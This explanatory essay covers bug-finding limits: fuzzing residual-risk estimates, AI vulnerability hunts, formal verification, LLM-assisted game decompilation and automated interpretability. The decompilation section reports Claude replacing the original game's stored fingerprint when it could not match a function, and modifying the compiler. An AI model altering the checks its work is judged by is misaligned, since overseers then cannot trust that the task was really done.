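| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.5 minutes | 15 minutes |
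| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

The estimates were right, since AFL found few new paths during the rest of the week. The last row alone would have suggested the opposite, that the search was nearly finished after 12 hours and going well after 24.

A related formula estimates how many paths the fuzzer could ever find. It adds *a*²/(2*b*) to the number already seen, where *a* is the number of paths seen once and *b* the number seen twice. After 12 hours this gave 4,944 + 447²/(2 × 70), or about 6,370 paths. By the end of the week AFL had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408, so the early estimate was probably about 18% too high.

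### When the search has found no bug

AFL never crashed libjpeg-turbo. In this model a crash is also a species, so the chance that the next input causes a new crash, which researchers call the residual risk, is at most the chance that it reveals a new species. After 24 hours, that limit was about one in 1.3 million. Böhme argues that testing can show the absence of bugs "with a certain likelihood", in reply to Dijkstra's claim that it can never show their absence.

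This is a weak guarantee. AFL was running about 1,400 inputs a second, so a crash every 1.3 million inputs would be one every 15 minutes. A longer search would lower the limit, but the limit would still apply only to inputs that this fuzzer generates, and an attacker does not choose inputs at random.

One program in the *Driller* study crashes only if it reads the number 19,114,957. A million random inputs will almost certainly all take the same path, so no behaviour will have appeared exactly once and the estimated risk will be zero. The true chance of a crash is about one in 4.3 billion per input, so the estimate predicts very well what the fuzzer will find next. But anyone who reads the code can crash the program on the first attempt. The estimate also leaves out every failure that the test oracle doesn't detect.

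### Fuzzers that change as they search

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that inputs are drawn independently and that the odds never change. AFL breaks this assumption by keeping inputs that reach new code and altering them. Suppose a crash requires a file with a valid header followed by a false length. At first, AFL almost never produces a valid header. Once it has produced one, it makes thousands of variations on that file, and the crash becomes far more likely, which could not have been predicted from the earlier inputs.

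In Böhme's first tests, which totalled 8.2 months of fuzzing on six programs, the estimates were reasonably accurate for AFL anyway. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz later concluded, in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), that the standard estimates are systematically and substantially too low for greybox fuzzers. An engineer who stops when the estimated risk looks acceptable might have needed to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to bring the actual risk down to that level.

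For fuzzers that do not adapt, the usual estimate has the opposite fault. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, explain that researchers often count blocks of code instead of whole paths, and a single input can reach many new blocks at once. In their example, the hundredth input takes a long new branch, which raises the number of blocks seen only once from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by the 100 inputs gives an estimated "probability" of 10.21. They propose counting the inputs that reached at least one such block instead. There are three, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, this cut the typical error to about a fifth.

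They also tested adaptive fuzzers, the kind that finalists in both DARPA contests used. One existing method underestimated the chance of reaching new code by a factor of at least 100 on every program. Their own method did better but still overestimated it by a factor of about 30 on average. Overestimating is the safer error because it leads people to test for too long rather than stop too early.

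### Why new bugs cost more than known ones

When a search finds nothing, an obvious response is to use more computers. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied what this would achieve, using more than four years of processor time on almost 300 open-source programs. They estimated the effect of running thousands of machines by rescaling time, assuming that 64 machines would find in one minute a bug that one machine found in 64. This assumption is optimistic, because real machines lose time sharing their discoveries.

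In a set of 25 programs with known flaws, one machine took five hours and 40 minutes to find some of the flaws. With 512 machines, finding the same flaws would have taken less than a minute. But finding more flaws in the same time required multiplying the number of machines for each additional flaw.

In a hypothetical example from Böhme and Falk, Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, so it runs 2.5 million for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer and 250 million machines would then find at most five more.

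The species model explains both results. If one input in *N* triggers a bug, a fuzzer needs about *N* inputs to find it, and twice as many machines will get through them in half the time. The bugs that remain after a long search are the ones with a large *N*. Suppose a program has 40 bugs, ten at each of four levels of difficulty: one input in a million, in 10 million, in 100 million and in a billion. A fuzzer that draws inputs at random would find, on average:

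| Inputs run | Bugs found, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 17 |
| 100 million | 27 |
| 1 billion | 36 |

Each tenfold increase in work adds about ten bugs, as long as the program has bugs at every level of difficulty. If it had only the ten easiest, the fuzzer would find nearly all of them within five million inputs and then nothing more, no matter how many machines ran it. When a fuzzer has found nothing for a long time, that alone doesn't show whether the program has no bugs left or only difficult ones.

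Real programs are also less regular than the model. When Böhme and Falk measured how much of Wireshark the fuzzer reached in 45 minutes, 64 machines did no better than eight. In the XML library libxml2, progress unexpectedly sped up partway through, so extrapolating from the early results would have underestimated later progress.

### Whether language models change the curve

How hard a bug is to find depends on the method. A bug in the code that handles PDF forms may be among the hardest for a fuzzer to find but among the easiest for a language model that can write a script to produce the necessary PDF. Other bugs may be no easier to find than before. A new method can therefore find many bugs in code where the old methods had almost stopped finding any, but this doesn't show that each further bug has stopped getting harder to find.

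AISLE, a company that sells AI bug finding, argues in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that each new model moves the limit and "exposes a new tail behind it". On this view, language models shift the curve without changing its shape. AISLE has a commercial interest in bugs not running out, but its main example is good. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, still has bugs after a decade of continuous automated analysis.

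A model could change the shape if finding one bug made the next ones easier to find. This may have happened on a small scale in the 2025 final, where some machines patched several overflows in one shadowsocks function after triggering only some of them. A proper test would require running one model on the same code with increasing budgets, then fixing the bugs it found and repeating the search with a newer model. The largest bug hunt of 2026 kept adding projects and used several models, so its totals can't serve as that test.

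### From the contest to real software

After the 2025 final, DARPA offered the seven teams another $1.4 million to find and fix flaws in important real software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by the time the offer ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database SQLite, and DARPA had paid out $830,000. The article does not give the number of fixes.

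The teams had to adapt their machines, which had produced data for a scoring program rather than reports for people. Trail of Bits built a new system for medical devices because their software is usually available only as a binary, which is harder for language models to process than source code. The good results of 2025 therefore may not apply to binaries, which the 2016 machines analysed.

Anthropic's effort is much larger. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in critical software. Anthropic also uses Mythos and other Claude models to search open-source projects itself. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for the year to 2 November:

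| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by the maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported findings. The rows are not each a subset of the one before, because 3,225 of the reports went straight to maintainers without the outside review. Anthropic says that human review is the bottleneck and that patches take a long time to create, so the low number of fixes is not a sign that most of the findings were false.

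Some of the bugs were in code that others had already searched thoroughly. The dashboard lists seven published vulnerabilities in Wireshark, which the seven machines searched in 2025. A few of these may be in newer code, or in parts that no harness reached, but the earlier searches evidently left some bugs in Wireshark. In October, Claude models also found 493 security issues in 25 open-source projects. *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) reports that some of these led to fixes in OpenSSH, which people use to log in to remote computers.

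By May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 projects (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). That is 5.7 per project, compared with 7.5 in November. These figures show no sign of bugs running out, but they mostly reflect how fast people could review and send reports. The later total also includes many more unreviewed findings.

### Disputes over the count

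A much less favorable analysis by the security company VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counts only 217 fixes, just 15 of them since September. These figures come from Anthropic's public ledger, which lists only 7,349 of the findings. Since September, the dashboard's total of patched findings has risen from 421 (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*) to 629. According to Cornelißen (2026), *Glasswing*, neither count includes flaws that Anthropic's partners find and quietly fix in their own software.

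VulnCheck also argues that about 1,670 findings marked as duplicates are bugs that other people found and fixed first. But in *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of its own. The species model depends on such repeats, since a search that keeps finding the same bugs may be running out of new ones it can find. However, the dashboard doesn't show how often Claude found each bug, so outsiders can't calculate the Good-Turing estimate.

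A stronger criticism concerns the accuracy of the findings. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of those they reviewed, but that figure includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix. The maintainers of curl received 34 reports from a separate Anthropic service, without that outside review. They decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and that six were low-severity vulnerabilities, and they had not yet decided on the other nine. Both results can be right, because the firms judged whether a bug was real and curl's maintainers judged whether it threatened security, so the number of bugs found in a program depends partly on who reviews the reports and what they count.

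### Comparing independent searches

Even an accurate count of the bugs found would not show how many are left. A second, independent search can help estimate that number. Ecologists do this with animals by marking the ones they catch, releasing them, and counting how many marked ones are in the next catch.

Suppose one search of a program finds 40 bugs and another finds 30, with 20 in common. The second search found half of the first one's bugs, so it probably found about half of all the bugs, which puts the total at about 60. Together the searches found 50, leaving about ten. If each search had found the same number of bugs but only two were in common, the same calculation would give 40 × 30/2 = 600 bugs, with more than 500 still to find.

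The 2025 final allows a rare check of this method, because the organisers knew how many flaws they had planted. Ordinary fuzzers found 34 and the competing machines found 54, with 32 in common. The estimated total is therefore 34 × 54/32, or about 57. The two searches together had found 56, so the estimate implied that only about one was left. The organisers had planted 63, by DARPA's corrected count (it first announced 70), so seven were left.

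The estimate was too low because the searches were not independent. The machines used fuzzers too, so they tended to find and miss the same bugs as the ordinary fuzzers. Two language models with similar training might also overlook the same bugs, and their agreement would then make a program seem to have fewer bugs than it does.

Independent searchers sometimes find the same bug in real software. VulnCheck mentions an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. But one shared bug isn't enough to estimate how many bugs remain, because the estimate requires full lists from both searchers. For most of its findings, Anthropic has so far published at most a coded fingerprint, to give maintainers time to fix the flaws before attackers learn about them.

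A proof that a program can never write outside its memory needs none of these estimates, because it also covers executions that no search would have reached.

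## Exhaustive results in software: proofs and full decompilation

Suppose a function stores a name in a space of 16 characters, numbered 0 to 15. It stops if the name's length, *n*, is more than 16. Otherwise it sets a counter *i* to 0 and, as long as *i* is less than *n*, copies character *i* of the name into position *i* and adds 1 to *i*. To prove that it never writes outside the space, we have to show that *i* is between 0 and 15 at every write:

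1. *i* starts at 0 and only increases, so it is never below 0.
2. The function writes only when *i* is less than *n*.
3. The check ensures that *n* is at most 16, so *i* is at most 15.

This proof covers every possible name, although nobody has run the function. If the programmer had written "as long as *i* is less than or equal to *n*", *i* could reach 16, and the proof would fail at the step where the bug is.

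In formal verification, people or machines write such proofs in a language that lets a program, the proof checker, confirm every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes proofs an ideal job for language models. A model can write nonsense without doing any harm, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Nobody needs to read the proof, but it still rests on several assumptions:

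- The specification, meaning the exact statement to prove, has to be the one people care about. A function that copied nothing at all would also never write outside the space.
- The compiler has to translate correctly, if the proof is about source code.
- The hardware has to work. For example, memory must not change the value of *i* by itself.
- The environment has to behave as expected. If another part of the program can change *n* after the check, the third step fails.

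### What it cost to verify seL4 by hand

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and the processor. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes its developers' main result, a proof that the kernel's roughly 10,000 lines of C always do what a detailed specification requires. This rules out buffer overflows, which would make the kernel depart from the specification. The developers also proved that seL4 enforces its access rules and can keep programs in separate partitions from interfering with one another. They proved that the binary preserves the meaning of the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

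The seL4 proof comes close to accounting for all the behaviour of one small program. Designing and writing seL4 took two person-years. The proof work took 20, of which 11 went on proving seL4 correct and nine on developing the methods and tools. The proof has 480,000 lines, or 48 for every line of C. At 11 person-years per 10,000 lines, proving Wireshark's 4.9 million lines correct would take about 5,400 person-years, and somebody would first have to write a specification.

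CompCert, a verified compiler for most of the C language, took only three person-years, including writing the compiler. Fisher and colleagues suggest that one reason was its simple specification. A compiler is correct if the program it produces behaves as the source code prescribes, whereas no short statement describes everything a microkernel should do. CompCert also works in more than ten stages, and its developer could prove each one correct independently.

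### Attacking verified aircraft

While DARPA was preparing the Cyber Grand Challenge, it was funding High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme to build vehicle software with proofs. The test vehicles included a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Fisher and colleagues, two of whom worked at DARPA, report how professional hackers tried to break into the vehicles.

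The hackers began with the original vehicles. They had six weeks, all the documentation and the source code, and they found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. They connected to the quadcopter in mid-flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls.

The researchers then replaced much of the quadcopter's software. They proved that the new version was free of memory errors, that it dropped every message that was malformed or from an unauthorised sender, and that it eventually acted on every valid message it received. The hackers were allowed to attack only by wireless. They again had six weeks and full access to the source code, but this time they did not get in.

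That result is less impressive than it sounds. The original quadcopter had no security at all, so checking who had sent each message would probably have prevented the mid-flight takeover, even without a proof. The six weeks without a successful attack were also another search that found nothing.

In the next, more informative test, the researchers used seL4 to divide an onboard computer into two partitions. One contained the verified code for communicating with the ground, and the other ran Linux and an unverified camera application. They gave the hackers full control of the Linux partition, as if an earlier attack had already succeeded. The hackers destroyed the camera application while the quadcopter was flying, but could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight. They could not break out on the helicopter either.

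The seL4 proof therefore made it unnecessary to verify Linux or the camera application. Fisher and colleagues recommend verifying only the code on which a system's security depends. DARPA reports that parts of the US government and industry have since adopted the tools.

### Looking for bugs in verified software

A study of compilers provides a better comparison, because the researchers ran the same search on verified and unverified code. They used Csmith, a tool from John Regehr and colleagues that generates random C programs, and compiled each program with several compilers. If the compiled versions printed different answers, at least one compiler had made a mistake, so the researchers did not need to know the right answer in advance.

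By 2011 Csmith had found 325 bugs in C compilers, including a few in CompCert. According to Fisher and colleagues, CompCert's bugs were in the part that reads the source code, which nobody had verified yet, and in its model of the hardware. CompCert's proof had assumed that both were correct. In the middle part, which does most of the translation, Csmith found bugs in every other compiler it tested but none in CompCert, after about six years of processor time. CompCert does less to speed up programs than the other compilers do, which leaves less room for error, but that alone is unlikely to explain why Csmith found no bugs there. CompCert's developers have since fixed and verified the part that reads the source code.

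Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found a similar pattern in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They examined three verified systems in which several computers work together, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the verified part to the network, files and other software, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the verified protocols. Some of the bugs could crash a server or give a user a wrong answer.

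In both studies, the proofs held where they applied. An attacker or tester would do best to examine the proofs' assumptions, which are usually much smaller than the program.

### Proofs for 123 existing libraries

Fisher and colleagues advised against trying to verify existing software. The original programmers will not have made choices that simplify a proof, and the verifiers have to work out from the code and documentation what the software is supposed to do. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had verified 123 existing open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem.

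The libraries were all part of OSS-Fuzz, the fuzzing service behind the 2025 contest's projects, so people had already written harnesses (fuzzing entry points) for them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved the same kind of property for 239 of these entry points: for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers wrote into the code).

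The machines in the 2025 final looked for an input to a harness that would make the program fail. Claude's proofs show that no such input exists. The number of possible inputs they cover has more than 150 million digits.

The proofs are about binaries, so a compiler bug can't invalidate them. But they depend on a model of the computer in which each program runs as a single thread, with all its libraries built in and a fixed amount of memory, on Linux and a RISC-V processor. RISC-V is a relatively simple processor design that few people use to run these libraries. The proofs do not cover functions that the harnesses never call, and some apply only to versions of the code that Claude had patched.

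Anthropic said the work took a few weeks. Its post lists 15 contributors, so even if all of them had worked full-time for a month, the total would have been little more than one person-year, not counting the tools they started with. This is far less than the 20 person-years for seL4, but the seL4 team proved much more than that their program doesn't crash.

The proofs contain about 180 million lines, 375 times as many as seL4's, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. The proof for a binary with 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines. Such a proof has to include the many facts needed to rule out a crash, for instance that a counter stays below a limit throughout a loop, but it doesn't need to state what the library is for.

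Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat. Nobody can prove that a program never overflows if it sometimes does, so attempting a proof can be a very good way to find bugs, even if the attempt fails.

Other researchers are working on the more common x86 processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about every run of one x86 binary, from the moment Linux starts it. Before such a program reaches its own code, it runs a long start-up routine from the standard C library, which includes comparing text. The comparison function that Leip's team had to handle has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, compared with 14 instructions and four jumps in a simple RISC-V version.

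Leip's proof shows that every run that reaches the program's main function ends in a specified way, but it doesn't rule out a crash during start-up. It also assumes one particular processor, an operating system that grants every request for memory, and no outside interference. The project had started only about six weeks earlier, so these restrictions may soon be lifted.

### When nobody has written the specification

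As proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that asking a model to formalise some code is an effective way to find bugs but doesn't yet show whether the code is correct. Their company sells verification services, so they have a reason to stress the part that still needs experts. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, draws on experience with verified libraries to argue that developers should state exactly what they have verified and what they assume, even though it is tempting to simplify the guarantees for a wider audience.

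A program that never crashes can still have logic bugs, such as a shop's website accepting the same discount code twice. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of searching for such bugs with language models and finds that the simplest ones work best, though none of them proves that a program has no logic bugs.

A proof can cover more when a written standard defines what counts as correct. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard.

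Andrews and Zhang (2026) explain in *Formalizing CPython* that Python has no precise written definition, and that in practice CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, defines the language. They had a Claude model rewrite CPython function by function in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The model tested each rewritten function against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it.

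By November, a second agent had reviewed and approved 4,071 functions, or 16% of CPython. The work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash Python or corrupt its memory. But an exact copy of CPython includes its bugs, so someone still has to decide which behaviour is a mistake.

A model of a program can also differ from the program. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes verifying a model of one feature of the Monad blockchain. This caught problems in the design but could miss problems where the code departed from the model. In another part of Monad, a proof about the code itself exposed a fault that an ordinary review by Claude had missed.

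### Rebuilding source code, byte for byte

People who restore old video games have achieved a different kind of exhaustive result. They often have only the binary, so they write new source code for it, one function at a time, and compile it with the compiler the original developers used. If the result is identical to the original binary, byte for byte, they have a match. *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero*, by the developer gambiconf, lists *Super Mario 64* and *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* among the games matched completely.

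Language models have made this much faster. Chris Lewis used Claude to help decompile *Snowboard Kids 2*, a 1999 Nintendo 64 game. Lewis's *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude* describes the method. A simple statistical model ranked the functions by estimated difficulty, then Claude, working unsupervised, tried to match the easiest one left and gave up if it made no progress. The matched share of the code soon rose from about 25% to 58%. Lewis's *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation* reports that the share later reached about 75% and then almost stopped rising, with 124 functions left. Claude gave up almost immediately on functions of more than 1,000 instructions.

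Long functions are also harder to match in other projects. For a later version of *Super Mario 64*, tangOS decomps, a group that hosts such projects, reports matches for about 98% of functions but only 91% of the bytes of code, so the unmatched functions are on average about five times as long as the matched ones. With help from two other people and Claude, gambiconf has matched 51% of the code in *Klonoa: Empire of Dreams*, a 2001 game with unusually long functions.

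A byte-for-byte comparison is stricter than the tests that incorrect patches passed in the 2025 final, but agents still found ways around it. When Claude couldn't match one function, it replaced the stored fingerprint of the original game with a new one, and Lewis had to discard all the work that followed. On *Klonoa*, it modified the compiler, which gambiconf thought was justified until more experienced people pointed out that it wasn't.

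### What a match leaves out

If every function matches, the new source code accounts for every instruction in the binary, and the compiled program behaves exactly like the original on every input. But many different source files produce the same bytes. If a function multiplies a number by three and halves it, the source could name it "function_212" or "damage_after_critical_hit", and the compiler would produce the same instructions. Comparing the bytes therefore can't detect a wrong name or a misleading comment. Willison (2025) quotes Lewis's view that identical bytes are not enough, and that the code should also be simple and resemble what programmers wrote at the time.

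Names are easy to get wrong. While exploring *Klonoa*, Claude noticed that a number in memory went down whenever the main character was hurt. It concluded that the character drops a "dream stone" when hit, because it had mistaken the game for one like *Sonic the Hedgehog*. Source code containing that mistake could still have matched the original perfectly.

A person can also know what a function does without being able to match it. Lewis knows that one of the remaining functions in *Snowboard Kids 2* calculates an inverse square root. It has only 86 instructions, but neither Lewis nor Claude had managed to match it after months of trying.

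Even good source code for every function wouldn't list everything the game can do. Lewis came across an unknown cheat code while documenting the part of the program that handles cheats. In *Klonoa*, Claude found a minigame that had gone unnoticed for 25 years. To reach it, a player has to open the screen for deleting saved games by holding five buttons while the game starts, then hold Up and press Select.

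A complete match would have reproduced that minigame and every bug in the original, and a proof that the game never crashes would have covered every run in which someone played the minigame. Someone could have both and still not know that the minigame existed, or whether the developers had meant to leave it in.

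## Automated description of every part of a neural network

Restoring a game's source code makes sense because programmers once wrote some. Nobody ever wrote source code for a neural network, but researchers who want a complete account of one often compare their work to taking a binary apart. The best-known version of this comparison comes from Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) matches the parts like this:

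| Ordinary program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary | Parameters, the numbers that training produces |
| Processor | Architecture, the fixed plan for combining parameters with an input |
| Memory while the program runs | Activity, the numbers that the network computes for one input |
| Variable | Neuron or feature |

A network computes in layers. Roughly, each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a parameter called a weight, then adds up the results to get its own activity. To understand a weight, one must therefore know what the neurons at both ends respond to. In the image-recognition network InceptionV1, for example, a neuron that responds to wheels feeds one that responds to cars. Olah's *Interpretability* (2021) explains that the weights between them should be positive only for the bottom of the image, because cars have their wheels there.

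Nobody can test an operating system on every input, but reverse engineers can often work out what it does from its code, which is a finite description of its behavior on all inputs. Olah hopes that a neural network's parameters can serve as the same kind of description, though he expects reading them to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program.

### Where the comparison breaks down

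A processor's manual lists its instructions, so an analyst who finds a "compare" or a "jump" in a binary knows what that step does. A neural network has no comparable set of distinct instructions, since nearly all of its parameters just multiply a number.

A program's memory is also easier to divide into meaningful pieces, since most bytes represent a single thing, while a neuron often responds to several. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* mentions one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own mixture of neurons. Such a mixture is a direction in the network's activity, and researchers call it a feature if it appears to represent something identifiable.

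The most basic difference is that training turns a goal directly into parameters. As Olah said in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), "there was never anything like source code in the middle". People who decompile a game can compile their version and compare its bytes with the original, but a network has no original source to recover and no programmer whose intentions would determine what a neuron is for.

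The closest equivalent in interpretability to a byte-for-byte match is one of the tests Olah proposed in 2021 for a fully reverse-engineered network. Someone who understands the network should be able to reproduce it by writing its weights by hand, without looking at the originals. By then, researchers had roughly done this for the part of InceptionV1 that detects curves, which has about 50,000 parameters. Olah estimated that about 30% of the whole network's neurons had been reverse-engineered.

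### Describing 307,200 neurons

OpenAI made the first automated attempt to cover an entire language model. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out the procedure:

1. Explain. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 pieces of text and found the 20 that made a neuron most active. GPT-4 used these to write a short description. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* gives the example "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".
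2. Simulate. GPT-4 then received only the description and some text, and guessed how active the neuron would be at each word.
3. Score. The researchers calculated the correlation between the guessed and the real activity. A perfect description would score 1 and a useless one about 0.

All 307,200 neurons got a description, but most of the descriptions were poor. OpenAI's announcement of the work reports that just over 1,000 (about 0.3%) scored at least 0.8. GPT-4 also did worse than human explainers, and scores dropped sharply for larger models.

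The scores were probably low partly because single neurons were the wrong things to describe. When the researchers searched one layer for mixtures of neurons that were easy to explain, the average score rose from 0.147 to 0.718. However, the model doesn't necessarily use the mixtures that are easy to explain.

Even a perfect score would not have shown what a neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that becomes active at full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. The description "active at full stops" would be accurate in both cases.

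### From neurons to features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that looks for useful mixtures of neurons. Suppose a model's activity at some point consists of 1,000 numbers. The autoencoder converts them into strengths for, say, 10,000 features, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original numbers from the few that are active:

activity ≈ strength<sub>1</sub> × direction<sub>1</sub> + strength<sub>2</sub> × direction<sub>2</sub> + …

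Training keeps both the error and the number of active features low. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used this method to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model. Typical autoencoders now have millions of features, according to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025).

The autoencoder learns its features without labels, so they have to be labelled afterwards, and there are millions of them, so a language model has to do it. The procedure is still close to OpenAI's. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two language models each write one-sentence descriptions of the features, then each uses the other's descriptions to predict where a feature will be active in new text. Some of the new text is difficult because a similar feature is active there instead.

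### How everything can have a label and little have an explanation

A claim about how much of a network researchers have described can refer to the share of its parts that have labels, the accuracy of those labels, or the share of the network's computation that the labelled parts reproduce. OpenAI's 2023 project labelled every part, but very few of the labels were accurate. Even when labels are accurate, the labelled parts may reproduce little of the network's computation.

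Suppose an autoencoder has 10,000 features, of which 50 are active at a typical word, and each feature has a label that correctly predicts whether it is active 99% of the time. The labels will correctly identify about 50 active features, but they will also wrongly predict that 1% of the 9,950 inactive ones, or about 100, are active. About two-thirds of the features predicted to be active will therefore be inactive.

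Tests of single labels can easily hide this problem because they tend to use similar numbers of active and inactive examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses up to 50 active examples and 50 random inactive ones per feature, and the imaginary labels would get about 99 of those 100 right.

The features also miss some of the model's activity, because the autoencoder only approximates it. To measure the loss, researchers can replace the original activity with the rebuilt version and see how much worse the model's predictions get. Suppose the model normally predicts 60% of words correctly, but only 20% when researchers erase one layer's activity. If it predicts 50% correctly with that layer's rebuilt activity, the features have preserved 30 of the 40 percentage points that erasing the layer removes, or 75%.

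In a stricter test, a language model guesses from the labels alone how active each feature should be, and the researchers put those guesses into the model being studied. If that model then predicts 25% of words correctly, the labels account for only five of the 40 points, even though every feature has a label.

Leo Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse models, includes this kind of substitution among the measures that researchers should try to improve. Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) adds that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest measures anyone can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones.

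Even a bigger autoencoder might not describe a model completely. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* points out that a large enough catalogue of features would do so only if the model's whole computation consists of features and each feature stands for something interpretable. Both assumptions could be false. A model might also use features that don't match any human concept.

### Testing the labels

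The best way to test a labelling method is to apply it to units whose correct descriptions are already known. Atkinson and Feucht describe an experiment in which Singh, Hsu and colleagues built artificial units that responded to chosen subjects, such as mathematics or sarcasm. Their method found the right description for 88% of the units, and for about 67% when they added noise or restricted the available text. These figures may be too high, because the text came from the same dataset as the subjects.

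Another system, MAIA, was an early agent for this kind of research. It studied image models by choosing or generating pictures, checking how a neuron responded, and using the result to design its next experiment. On artificial neurons whose correct descriptions were known, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of an older method, and slightly preferred them to descriptions written by people. But real features have no known correct descriptions to check against, and many are probably less tidy than artificial ones.

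For real features, the judge is usually another language model. *C²R* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini's verdicts matched those of human judges 97.3% of the time. This is good evidence that a cheap model can replace a human judge, but the same unrepresentative examples could mislead both.

Several recent papers give reasons for caution. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) treats automatic labels as hypotheses and examines whether a feature could represent abnormal behaviour without its label showing this. *DECODE* (2026) describes "feature absorption", in which a feature seems to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions that another feature covers. For example, a feature for cities might stay inactive for Paris because Paris has its own feature. Testing one feature at a time doesn't reveal this, because each feature looks fine by itself.

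The scores have problems too. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) traces most of their variation to how researchers set up the labelling process. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) finds shortcuts in the structure of the test data. A survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), mentions checks that randomise parts of the autoencoder or the model itself. If a randomised model's features scored equally well, the scores would be weak evidence of what the original model had learned.

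The survey also distinguishes three claims about a feature that seems to represent sentiment: that it predicts whether a review is positive, that researchers can use it to make the model's output more positive, and that the model uses it to judge the review. Each claim needs its own test, and a label that predicts the feature's activity supports only the first.

### Training models to be easier to read

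Gao and colleagues instead trained new models whose computations are easier to follow. They forced most weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then wrote 20 simple tasks in the programming language Python and removed as much of each model as they could without ruining its performance on a task. The remaining part, which they call a circuit, was about 16 times smaller than the circuit in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

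One task was to end a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that began it. The circuit for this task needs only nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later part of the model finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. Removing everything else from the model hardly affected performance on the task, while removing only the circuit severely damaged it.

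A second circuit counts brackets to decide whether a list is inside another. It averages over all the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. The prediction was correct, and very long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction about unfamiliar inputs is much better evidence of understanding than a label that fits examples like those used to write it.

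These circuits still explain selected behaviours rather than the whole model. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections, but the circuit uses only nine of them. The other 32 must either do something else or do nothing useful.

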